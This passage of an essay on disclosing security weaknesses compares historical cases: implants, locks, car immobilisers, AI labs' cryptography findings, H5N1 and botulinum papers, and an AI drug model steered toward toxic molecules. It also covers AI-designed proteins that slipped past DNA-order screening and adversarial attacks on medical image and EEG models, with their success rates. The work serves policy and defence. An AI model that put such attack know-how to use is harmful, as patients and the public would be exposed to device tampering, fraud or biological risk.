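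Moe has also worked through official channels. A 2020 US government advisory credited Moe and two colleagues with finding weaknesses in a Biotronik home monitor. Its main advice to patients was to keep the monitor under their own control and to use only one from a trusted source. Patients can follow that advice for a bedside monitor, but they have no equivalent precaution for a pacemaker that accepts unauthorised software.

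### Locks and cars that no update could reach

In 2002, Matt Blaze, a cryptographer then at AT&T, analyzed mechanical locks as if they were computer systems. Many large buildings have a master key that opens every door, while each occupant's key opens only one. Blaze found that someone with little skill, an ordinary key and access to its lock could work out the master key without taking the lock apart or leaving a trace.

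AT&T sent an alert to police forces across the United States before the work became widely known in January 2003. Blaze then published a full account. Locksmiths were angry, partly because many of them already knew the method. An instructor at the lock maker Schlage told *The New York Times* that the company taught it to locksmiths. Building managers, who decided which locks to buy, had generally not heard of it. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, use Blaze's experience to show that professions can have very different moral views on publishing a weakness.

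There was no general fix. Building owners could install more resistant locks or stop using master keys, but both options were expensive or inconvenient. It is unclear how often anyone misused the method, before or after publication. Blaze's paper gave some help to criminals who were not locksmiths, but it also alerted owners of master-keyed buildings to a risk that the locksmith trade had kept from them.

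The second case concerned car immobilisers, which stop the engine from starting unless a chip in the key identifies itself correctly. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege found how to defeat Megamos Crypto, a chip used by Volkswagen and many other manufacturers. They told the chip's maker in November 2012, about nine months before they planned to present their paper at the USENIX Security conference.

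"Dismantling Megamos Crypto" described weaknesses in a chip used in car immobilisers. Volkswagen sued, and in June 2013 the High Court in London issued an interim injunction that stopped the researchers from publishing the chip's secret algorithm. They had extracted it from software that anyone could buy online, but the judge doubted that the software had a legitimate origin. The researchers had refused Volkswagen's proposal to publish the paper without the sensitive parts, because others could not then have checked the result. After a settlement, the paper was published in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

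The two-year delay did little for existing owners. Replacing the chips in keys and cars would have required a huge recall, and none followed. Police in several countries were reporting thefts by electronic means, but it isn't clear whether any thief used this attack. Volkswagen said in 2015 that its latest models resisted it, so a somewhat larger share of the cars on the road may have been safe by publication because of the delay. Meanwhile, owners of older cars did not know they might need a mechanical steering lock.

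These two cases resemble adversarial weaknesses in EEG decoders more closely than the pacemaker cases do. In each case, the weakness affected products from many companies, and no company could remove it with an update. Disclosure was most useful to owners as a reason to take other precautions or buy a different product. Such a reason helps someone choosing an EEG headset much more than it helps someone who already has an implant.

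### Weaknesses in encryption, December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both had been testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so there is no single vendor to notify. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

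Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or revealed how badly the findings damage them. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the discussions with the government began in the summer and involved Google to a lesser extent. The labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

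Reports differ on what the government asked for. According to a *New York Times* account summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked the two labs to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and helps protect American systems. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every lab complied. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA was disputing such accounts. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and it defends continued testing as a way to give defenders time.

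According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. Limiting the research to a few people reduces that risk, but withholding a paper does not, because the results are still on a company's computers. Similarly, an embargo on an EEG attack does not prevent theft if the team keeps its code on an ordinary university server.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have openly tried and failed to break it. She adds that nobody can assume a mathematical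 discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs, so a pause by legitimate researchers would leave adversaries free to make the same discovery. The essay's author note discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

The argument is persuasive against a long pause, especially if rivals are close behind, but weaker against a short one. If the leading labs are many months ahead, a brief pause could let other organisations replace vulnerable systems before the attack improves. The public cannot judge the size of that lead, partly because the companies are keeping the discovery dates secret.

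Post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, can replace the affected cryptography. They rest on different mathematics, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027, rather than several years from now. Other organisations may take much longer. Nobody has reported misuse, but the NSA warned in its advisory of 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Changing the encryption now cannot protect data they have already copied.

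Partial disclosure also caused problems. The NSA's advisory mentioned recent discoveries without identifying them, and people online soon speculated that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that two of the most common cryptographic methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, were affected. British officials stressed that there was no immediate threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the joint statement appeared. The companies could probably have prevented some of this by publishing the statement on the same day as the advisory.

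Anthropic had been much more open when less was at stake. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in real use. On 30 November, the company also published attacks on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption. According to Goldwasser, these attacks would need quantum computers far beyond any that exist. The company seems to publish attacks that are impractical or affect nothing in use, and to withhold those that threaten deployed systems.

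Researchers who study learned models could adopt the same rule, but they would often struggle to apply it. A cryptographer can usually tell which systems use a given cipher, but few device makers reveal which kind of model they use. The NSA could also tell everyone to move to post-quantum standards, whereas researchers have no equivalent to offer for learned models, and no regulator can yet recommend a better alternative to current EEG decoders.

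### Whether publicity moves makers

The table compares the cases by who heard first and what followed. "Remedy" includes recalls and mitigations.

| Case | Told before the public | Time from publication to remedy | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master-keyed locks, 2003 | Police | No general remedy | Unclear |
| Medtronic defibrillator, 2008 | Not stated | None announced for that model | None |
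| Medtronic insulin pumps, 2011 | Not clear | Nearly 8 years, to the recall | None |
| Car immobiliser, 2013 and 2015 | Chip maker | None for existing cars | Unclear |
| St. Jude implants, 2016 | A short seller | 4.5 to 20 months | None |
| Neurostimulator, 2018 | Not clear | Unknown, maker not named | None |
| Biotronik pacemaker, 2026 | Not reported | None reported | None |
| Internet encryption, 2026 | US government | About 6 months planned, for two companies | None |

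The St. Jude case is the best evidence that publicity prompts companies to act. The company had known of one weakness since 2014, and the first update came less than five months after the short seller's report. Another Medtronic case also supports this. In January 2017 Rios and Butts privately reported that the programmers for its heart implants did not properly protect their software downloads. They went public in August 2018, after 19 months without an adequate fix. In October 2018 Medtronic shut down the download network, and the FDA issued the notice that *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* describes.

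The 2008 and 2011 demonstrations also made national news, but Medtronic took many years to deal with similar flaws. When Radcliffe gave the talk on insulin pumps, the FDA had no detailed guidance on cybersecurity. It issued guidance for new devices in 2014 and for devices already in use in 2016. By the time of the St. Jude case, it could investigate the claims itself and then send a warning letter. The insulin-pump recall came days after a private demonstration to the FDA and months after the public one. Publicity seems to work mainly by getting a regulator's attention, and it works faster if the regulator has the power and expertise to act.

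In the United States, no regulator reviews the security of a wellness headset before sale, so someone who has attacked one would have to rely on embarrassing the company or warning its customers. A team that has attacked an implant in a clinical trial is in a better position, because the FDA can halt the trial.

Publicity also cannot speed up a repair that nobody knows how to make. It did not lead to a general fix for master-keyed locks or for cars already on the road. Most of the implant flaws were easier to fix in principle, because engineers already knew how to encrypt a radio link and authenticate a command, but fixing them still took between several months and more than a decade.

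None of the implant cases led to a known attack on a patient, which is some reassurance for researchers who publish, especially since the defibrillator findings have been public for 18 years. But most of the teams withheld details, so these cases give little evidence of what would have happened if they had released working attacks. Doctors also seldom examine an implant for tampering after a patient dies, so they could mistake an attack for a malfunction or for the disease itself.

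These precedents are also a biased sample, because cases become well known through conflict. Hardly anyone writes about a case in which a researcher reports a flaw, the maker fixes it and both publish a routine advisory. Radcliffe's 2016 report to Johnson & Johnson, for example, is much less famous than his 2011 talk. Including more cases like the 2016 report would make private reporting look more effective and publicity less necessary.

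Other missing cases would have the opposite effect. Some researchers must have reported a flaw, heard nothing and moved on, or signed a confidentiality agreement and never published. In those cases private reporting failed and the public never found out. The US government's archive of medical device advisories would give a fairer sample than the famous disputes, and researchers could use it to compare how long manufacturers took to respond with and without press coverage. It would still omit any flaw whose finder gave up before an advisory appeared.

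## Precedents from biosecurity

Computer security researchers who delay publication usually expect someone to write a fix in the meantime. Biologists who study dangerous viruses and toxins can rarely count on that, because vaccines and treatments take months or years to develop. A virus that gets out can also copy itself and reach people far away. And because companies make DNA to order from a written sequence, the text of a biology paper can come unusually close to being the virus or toxin itself.

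These worries grew after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. A year later, scientists announced that they had made poliovirus chemically. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first private efforts to prevent misuse of made-to-order DNA to that experiment. In 2003, the editors of several leading journals announced that they might occasionally have to change or reject a paper whose potential harm outweighed its benefits. The US government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which can recommend withholding details but cannot order it.

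Even so, biologists nearly always published in full. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, discussed a botulinum report from that year and knew of no earlier life-science paper published with details removed for security reasons. The norm that biologists developed was mainly to consider, before publication, whether to withhold details.

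### Bird flu, 2011 and 2012

H5N1 bird flu has killed roughly half the people with confirmed infections, but it does not spread easily between people. In 2011 two teams made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans in flu experiments. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both.

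In December 2011 the NSABB recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions of the H5N1 studies but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. It was worried about both bioterrorism and an accidental release, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The government passed the advice on to the authors and journals, who were free to ignore it. Officials hoped to give the missing details to scientists and health agencies with a good reason to see them, but never found a lawful and practical way to do so.

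The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. This time it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, according to KFF, a health policy organisation. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the revised papers did not appear to allow immediate misuse. The board also thought that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and that international cooperation on flu depended on sharing data freely.

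The authors had supplied more data in the meantime. Fouchier, for example, had clarified that ferrets did not die when they caught the virus through the air. A panel convened by the World Health Organization had also backed full publication in February, according to MDedge's *U.S. Biosecurity Board Synchs with WHO on H5N1 Flu Papers*.

The government had just introduced a policy for reviewing risky research, which let agencies ask for redactions, classify results or withdraw funding, and this influenced Paul Keim, the board's acting chair. Keim explained in National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* that the danger of the two H5N1 papers had always depended on which experiment came next, and that the board would now be watching for it. Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t* that the head of the NIH and the US health secretary accepted the board's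 advice in April. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

Nobody has reported any misuse of the papers in the 14 years since, which is consistent with the second decision but does not prove it right. The first decision had practical problems regardless of the danger. Fouchier had already described the main result at a conference in September 2011, and no organisation was ready to hold the details and decide who could see them. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts how the board lost the option of restricted access and had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

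The dispute also moved the argument to an earlier stage of research. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work for about a year, and that the government announced further rules in February 2013. A funder can intervene before there is anything to keep secret, whereas by the time a finished paper reaches an editor, the authors, reviewers and often a conference audience already know what is in it.

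### The botulinum report, 2013

Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat botulism with antitoxins. In October 2013 a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported the first new type of the toxin in more than 40 years, found in a sample from a sick baby. The team believed that no available antitoxin worked against it. Arnon asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the editors agreed. According to GBH's *Who's protecting whom from deadly toxin* (2014), he had first consulted several federal agencies.

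The journal normally required authors to release such sequences, so it had to waive that requirement. Its deputy editor said in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* that the restriction would end once an antitoxin existed. The editors therefore set no date for release, but doctors still learned immediately that a dangerous new toxin might be in circulation.

Casadevall and other biosecurity experts praised the decision, but they thought it left several questions open about how to handle future reports, according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin*. One obvious question is what happens if the authors have misjudged the danger.

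According to CIDRAP, researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin reported in 2015 that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin, so it was less of a threat than the first papers had suggested. This removed the reason for keeping the sequence secret, and it became public.

Withholding the sequence was reasonable for a team that believed no treatment existed. But other laboratories needed the sequence or the bacteria to test that belief, so the restriction probably made the mistake harder to find. Johnson (2014), a Wisconsin specialist who had studied the bacterium for 30 years, wrote to the journal about the "purported" new type. He pointed out that his laboratory was already authorised to handle the most dangerous toxins and had its own programme for managing dual-use research. Such laboratories could perhaps have checked the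 claim much sooner without the sequence becoming public.

### A drug-discovery model, 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses machine-learning models to look for new medicines. The models normally avoid molecules that are likely to be toxic. *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022) describes how a Swiss government institute that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited the company to speak about possible misuse at a conference. The company had not given the subject much thought, and it prepared for the talk by making a model favour toxicity.

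*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a drug-discovery model took less than six hours to propose about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons and others were new. The team made none of them. The paper reports the overall results but omits the new molecules and some details of the method.

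No government board reviewed the paper, so the authors and the journal decided whether to publish it. Two of the four authors came from outside the company and worked on the control of chemical and biological weapons. One of the two named peer reviewers, Carina Prunkl, specialises in AI ethics. The authors published mainly to alert their own field. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs.

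von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thought that the paper exaggerated the danger, partly because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. Someone who wants to poison people gains little from a long list of untested candidates and would still have to make one. The objection is fair as far as immediate harm goes. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the result, because a model's suggestions could become more useful as the models improve.

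There is still little evidence about whether the team withheld the right amount. Nobody has reported misuse, and the team had good reason not to test the predictions in a laboratory. Withholding details probably offered only modest protection, because similar software and data were already public and a specialist could have guessed the approach from a one-sentence summary. The list of molecules was the detail most worth withholding, since readers could learn the lesson without it.

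### DNA-order screening, 2023 to 2025

Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft worked with David Baker, a protein designer at the University of Washington, to test whether AI could rewrite a known toxin so that these checks missed it. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they sent the designs to four companies and that virtually all the designs passed.

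The three scientists presented the work at a workshop in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told them they probably should not distribute the paper. The scientists then worked in confidence with the companies that write or use screening software, modeling their approach on how computer security researchers handle a newly found flaw. In the larger study that followed, the team tested tens of thousands of computer-designed variants of 72 proteins. The software companies wrote updates, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

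Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the findings in *Science* in October 2025, two years after the workshop, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, they also described how they had managed the disclosure. Several of them worked for companies that make or screen DNA, which made it much easier to write and test the fixes but also gave some of them an interest in showing that the fixes worked.

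Anyone can read the paper, but the sensitive data and code are available only through tiered access, in which readers get different amounts of material depending on who they are and what they need it for. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, runs the system. It works roughly like this:

1. The authors sorted the withheld material by how hazardous it would be in the wrong hands.
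2. An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material.
3. Experts review the request.
4. A successful applicant signs an agreement on how they will use and protect the material.

IBBIS can also lower a restriction once the material is no longer dangerous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. The plan for the H5N1 papers failed because it had no organisation to hold the details and no rule for releasing them. IBBIS's provisions deal with that problem, but they still depend on the reviewers' judgement, and a person who passes the review could leak the material.

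So far the decision looks right. The defenders had working updates before the public heard about the weakness, and nobody has reported an attack that used it. But the companies had only reduced the weakness that the paper described, leaving a gap of about 3%. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre welcomed the early discovery but warned that screeners will also have to predict dangers from artificial proteins that do not exist yet.

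The size of the original danger is harder to judge because the team tested designs only on computers and could not say how many would be harmful. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues took up that question in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, using harmless proteins as substitutes. This method is a good model for other fields because it checks whether an attack is real without producing anything dangerous.

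A related issue is whether to name the companies that are easiest to fool. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which DNA suppliers might let a dangerous order through. They write for Sentinel Bio, which works to reduce biological risks. Their goal makes sense as long as some suppliers do not screen at all, but honest customers cannot reward the careful companies if they do not know which ones those are.

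### The warning about mirror life, 2024

The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Mirror bacteria would be artificial organisms made from the opposite versions of those molecules. Nobody can make them yet. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should try unless strong evidence shows it would be safe.

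Two authors explained the decision in Think Global Health. They expected that somebody could build such organisms within 10 to 30 years, and they feared that many of the immune defences of humans and other living things would not work against them. The warning carried unusual weight because some of the 38 authors had spent years working towards the technology themselves.

Publishing a warning could also have given somebody the idea. The authors judged this risk smaller than the risk that scientists would reach the goal through a series of harmless-looking steps without realising where they led. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a commentary on the paper, argues that the threat is avoidable only if people know about it. The authors had time, because an attacker who read the paper in 2024 could do nothing with it. Funders and the scientists working on the early steps could act at once.

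*A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) commented on a workshop about the safety and security of mirror-life research. In July 2026 the US government responded to the warning about mirror organisms by stopping federal funding for their creation, although some scientists think it is too early for a ban. It will be years before anyone can tell whether the danger was as great as feared.

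### Present US policy

The ban on mirror organisms is part of the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the 2024 rules. The policy mostly controls which experiments receive federal money. It prohibits funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and that could seriously harm society. One of these is making an agent spread more easily, so the policy would probably rule out federal funding for the H5N1 experiments today.

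Scientists must judge whether their own proposals fall under the ban and confirm their answer in writing. A new independent body will review borderline projects. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years.

The policy says much less about publication. It counts an information hazard as a possible harm to society and suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on borderline research. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the official summary, states that the policy is not meant to impede publication of basic or applied research. The policy also does not restrict purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of security concerns. Most of the computer work by Wittmann and colleagues would therefore fall outside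 the ban.

Much of the policy was not yet in operation in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency had set its own rules. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described the projects as paused in mid-November. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reported 40 paused projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

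Scientists disagree about the policy's likely effect. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks agencies could apply it in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Privately funded research is largely unaffected. According to CRS's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no general federal law on laboratory safety covers it, apart from rules on certain listed pathogens and toxins.

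Under a separate policy of 5 November 2026, federally funded researchers will have to buy DNA from suppliers that verify their customers and screen orders (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The NIH has set deadlines of 13 July 2027 for DNA and 11 October 2027 for benchtop machines that make it. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI calls on Congress to extend the requirement to other buyers. Until Congress does, suppliers can still sell unscreened DNA to private customers.

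### How far the cases apply to medical devices

An attack on a speller or an insulin app harms the person using it but does not spread to other patients, and the attacker usually has to gain access to each device separately. One exception is a corrupted decoder that a maker sends to all its customers, but the number of users still limits the harm, and the maker can withdraw the decoder once it discovers the problem. The St. Jude flaws put far fewer people at risk than a flu pandemic would. The main reason for extreme caution with H5N1 therefore does not apply to devices.

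The botulinum case is a closer match, because the toxin does not spread from person to person either. Arnon's team withheld the sequence because it thought doctors had no treatment. Researchers who can make a brain stimulator deliver harmful pulses could reasonably withhold the working details for the same reason, at least while the maker adds a limit on stimulation strength. Withholding details of an adversarial weakness in EEG decoders would be harder to justify. No complete fix is foreseeable, so a promise to publish after the fix could mean never publishing. Such a promise should include a date for reviewing whether secrecy is still justified.

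Wittmann and colleagues had a remedy that companies could send out as a software update, which made their two-year delay worthwhile. They also knew whom to tell, because a small number of tools did most of the screening. A team that fools EEG decoders has neither advantage. The same approach would work much better for a weakness in a shared toolkit such as MONAI, whose maintainers can write one fix for everybody.

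The two fields also differ in how many people could carry out a published experiment or attack. Experiments like Fouchier's require a specialised laboratory and years of training, so leaving out the method might stop most readers. Many people have what they need to attack stored brain recordings, which is a computer, public data and some knowledge of machine learning. Leaving a few steps out of a paper on such an attack would slow a specialist only slightly. Far fewer people can get within radio range of a particular patient or into a hospital network, so for many device attacks access is a bigger obstacle than knowledge.

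The drug-discovery case suggests that specific output is still worth withholding when the general idea is easy to copy. Urbina and colleagues published the warning but withheld the output. For an EEG speller, the equivalent output would be a finished disturbance that works against a named product, or code that produces one. Other researchers can learn how serious the weakness is from the success rates and a description of the conditions. But they also need some way to check the claim, as the botulinum mistake shows. An attack that worked on recordings from two people might fail on most others, and nobody outside the team can find this out if the team shares nothing.

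Biology now has organisations that can let qualified people check a result without releasing it to everyone. Government-authorised laboratories could have tested the toxin, and IBBIS holds the screening data. Device security has no obvious equivalent. CERT/CC passes reports to makers, but it does not run an archive where outside researchers can apply to see restricted attack data. The FDA deals with products, so it is poorly placed to hold attacks on research models. An archive for devices would need staff who understand both machine learning and medicine, and funding to pay them for as long as the material stayed restricted.

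Control through funding would also work poorly for these attacks. The US government can stop a virus experiment by refusing to pay for it, because such experiments are expensive and need special facilities, but a student can test an attack on an EEG decoder without a grant. US policy already reflects a similar limit, since it leaves most computational biology unrestricted.

The mirror-life warning is most relevant to devices that have not been built yet, such as insulin pumps in which a learned model chooses the dose. A general warning about attacks on such models could reach manufacturers while they are still designing the pumps, when attackers would have no pumps to target. The comparison is limited because mirror bacteria offer few benefits that scientists could not get otherwise, whereas a better insulin pump would help many people. A warning about learned models in pumps would therefore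 be a reason to add safeguards such as a dose limit, and only rarely to abandon the product.

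## The argument for publishing early

Researchers who publish an attack before any fix or rule exists are betting that the warning will prevent more harm than the attack causes. The full case for doing so has five premises:

1. Security costs less when makers build it in before they sell a device or surgeons implant it.
2. Capable attackers will find the weakness anyway.
3. Makers and regulators act on public evidence and neglect private warnings.
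4. Defences need many researchers, who need the details.
5. Few people use a product during its trials, so publication does least harm then.

Together, the premises support publishing early and in detail. Someone who doubts that researchers need the details could still favour an early warning that leaves out the method.

### Premise 1: security is cheaper before sale

In *Neurosecurity* (2009), Denning, Matsuoka and Kohno argued for early security work before anyone had reported an attack on a brain implant. They defined neurosecurity as computer security applied to neural engineering. Engineers already checked that neural devices were safe, and ethicists checked that they met ethical guidelines, but neither check ensured that a device could withstand someone who deliberately tried to alter, block or eavesdrop on neural signals. According to Next Nature's *The Next Hacking Frontier* (2009),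 Kohno, who had also worked on the 2008 defibrillator study, said that most new devices were not created with security in mind.

Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues (2016), in *Brainjacking*, explained why security is hard to add later. They used "brainjacking" to mean unauthorised control of an electronic brain implant, and they concentrated on deep brain stimulators. Most of these ran on non-rechargeable batteries that lasted up to ten years and required surgery to replace. Encryption and activity logs use power, so adding them to an existing design means patients need surgery sooner. No stimulator at the time could receive updates to its built-in software wirelessly, either. Someone designing a new device has more freedom, for instance to choose a larger battery.

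But designers who start early may prepare for the wrong attacks. The University of Wisconsin's *The next hacking frontier* quotes Justin Williams, a neural engineer there, who agreed in 2009 that it was never too early to think about security. Williams added that fear of future risks shouldn't impede the field and that existing devices were not susceptible to attack. Nine years later, however, Marin's team could send its own commands to a widely used neurostimulator.

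Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues developed the worry about timing in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, March 2019). They drew on the "procrastination principle" from the early internet, whose designers left many problems for users at the edges of the network to solve once those problems arose. Acting early on adversarial examples might make medical AI more resilient, but it might also commit medicine to a mistaken picture of the threat and to unwieldy rules that slow development. Finlayson and colleagues thought that keeping vulnerable algorithms out of use until they were robust might do more harm than good, because robustness was not close and the algorithms could improve care for millions of people.

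They did support smaller steps. When a camera or scanner captures an image, it could compute a "fingerprint", a short code that changes if anyone alters the image. An investigator could later compare this with the fingerprint of the image the algorithm received. Regulators could require this by extending the existing US rules for clinical laboratories.

The procrastination principle is a better argument against early regulation than against early publication, because makers can ignore a premature paper but not a premature rule. Putting off decisions also suited the internet because people could easily change the computers at its edges. An implant designer who puts off a security decision may be unable to change the result for more than a decade.

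A bigger difficulty is that makers may not use the time an early warning gives them. Bagley and colleagues wrote in July 2026, 17 years after *Neurosecurity*, that researchers had still done "concerningly little" on the subject. They list many existing methods that engineers could apply immediately, such as making a device accept only built-in software signed by a verified party. So the premise is probably true, but low-cost security does little good if makers don't adopt it.

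### Premise 2: capable attackers will find the weakness anyway

Pycroft and colleagues used this premise to justify their own paper. They acknowledged that an attacker could use the paper, but pointed out that the physiology was already in scientific journals. In their view, an attacker's main challenge was getting access to an implant, and their paper did not help with that.

Experiments on medical images suggest that an attacker may not need to invent much. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained three models on public data: one to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and one for melanoma in photographs of skin. All three started from the same widely used network, which others had already trained on everyday images.

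The team tried two kinds of attack. One changed the whole image in a way people could not see. The other added a visible patch designed to work on any image. For each kind, the team first attacked the model directly, then imitated an attacker without access to the model by preparing the attack on a separately trained network of the same design. As a control, it pasted in patches from real images that the model strongly associated with the wrong answer. The table shows how often each model was right.

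| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, with access to the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, without access | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Designed patch, with access | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Designed patch, without access | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each model chose between two answers, so an accuracy of 0% means the attacker always got the answer they wanted. The attacker without access still knew the design of the network. Finlayson and colleagues consider this realistic, because most successful medical image models start from one of a few public networks. They used a published attack method and a public software library, and released their own code. They also pointed out that image fingerprints can't reveal tampering if someone sticks a patch on the camera lens,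 because the fingerprint records the already altered image.

*SW-ProxyCE* (2026) uses publicly released EEG models to prepare attacks on private models built from them, without querying the private models. Developers may therefore gain little protection from keeping a decoder secret if they built it from a public model.

People may have little interest in carrying out these attacks. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, thought it unlikely that people would use them to hurt patients, and noted that pacemaker hacks had existed for more than a decade but few people seemed motivated to try them. Pycroft and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had attempted brainjacking. If the people with the skill to carry out the attacks are not interested, publication mainly informs people who lack that skill.

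Money is a more common motive than malice, and the *Science* article concentrates on it. American doctors and hospitals use billing codes to describe each visit to insurers, which increasingly use learned models to flag suspicious claims. Finlayson and colleagues describe medical fraud as a $250 billion industry. A common form is "upcoding", in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one it performed. Other practices are harder to judge. For patients with obesity, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors to list the conditions that make up metabolic syndrome instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers were likely to refuse a claim that named it. The codes are accurate, but the doctor has chosen them to get the claim approved.

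Adversarial examples could extend the same behaviour to images. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a melanoma model finds it suspicious. A dishonest dermatologist could alter the photographs, preferably of borderline moles, since experts disagree about those and fraud would be hard to prove. An insurer could alter images to make the model less suspicious and avoid paying. A company running a drug trial could alter the scans taken after treatment. Some motives would be sympathetic. A doctor might choose words that get a painkiller past an automated opioid check for a patient who badly needs it.

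All these people handle the data as part of their work, so they already have the kind of access that attackers of most implants would struggle to get. This makes the premise more plausible for billing and diagnosis. Many doctors who would refuse to submit a falsified image might be comfortable rotating a real one or choosing the most favourable of several. However, Finlayson conceded in the FAQ that attacks on images were not very realistic in 2019, because no insurers or regulators were known to use image models for approvals. There is also no obvious way to profit from making someone's EEG speller type the wrong letter.

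Some people attack patients for reasons other than profit. Pycroft and colleagues recount that in 2008 attackers put flashing images on a website for people with epilepsy, apparently for amusement. The attack took very little skill, which suggests that people with weak motives act when an attack is easy. This is a reason to publish a warning without including a finished attack tool.

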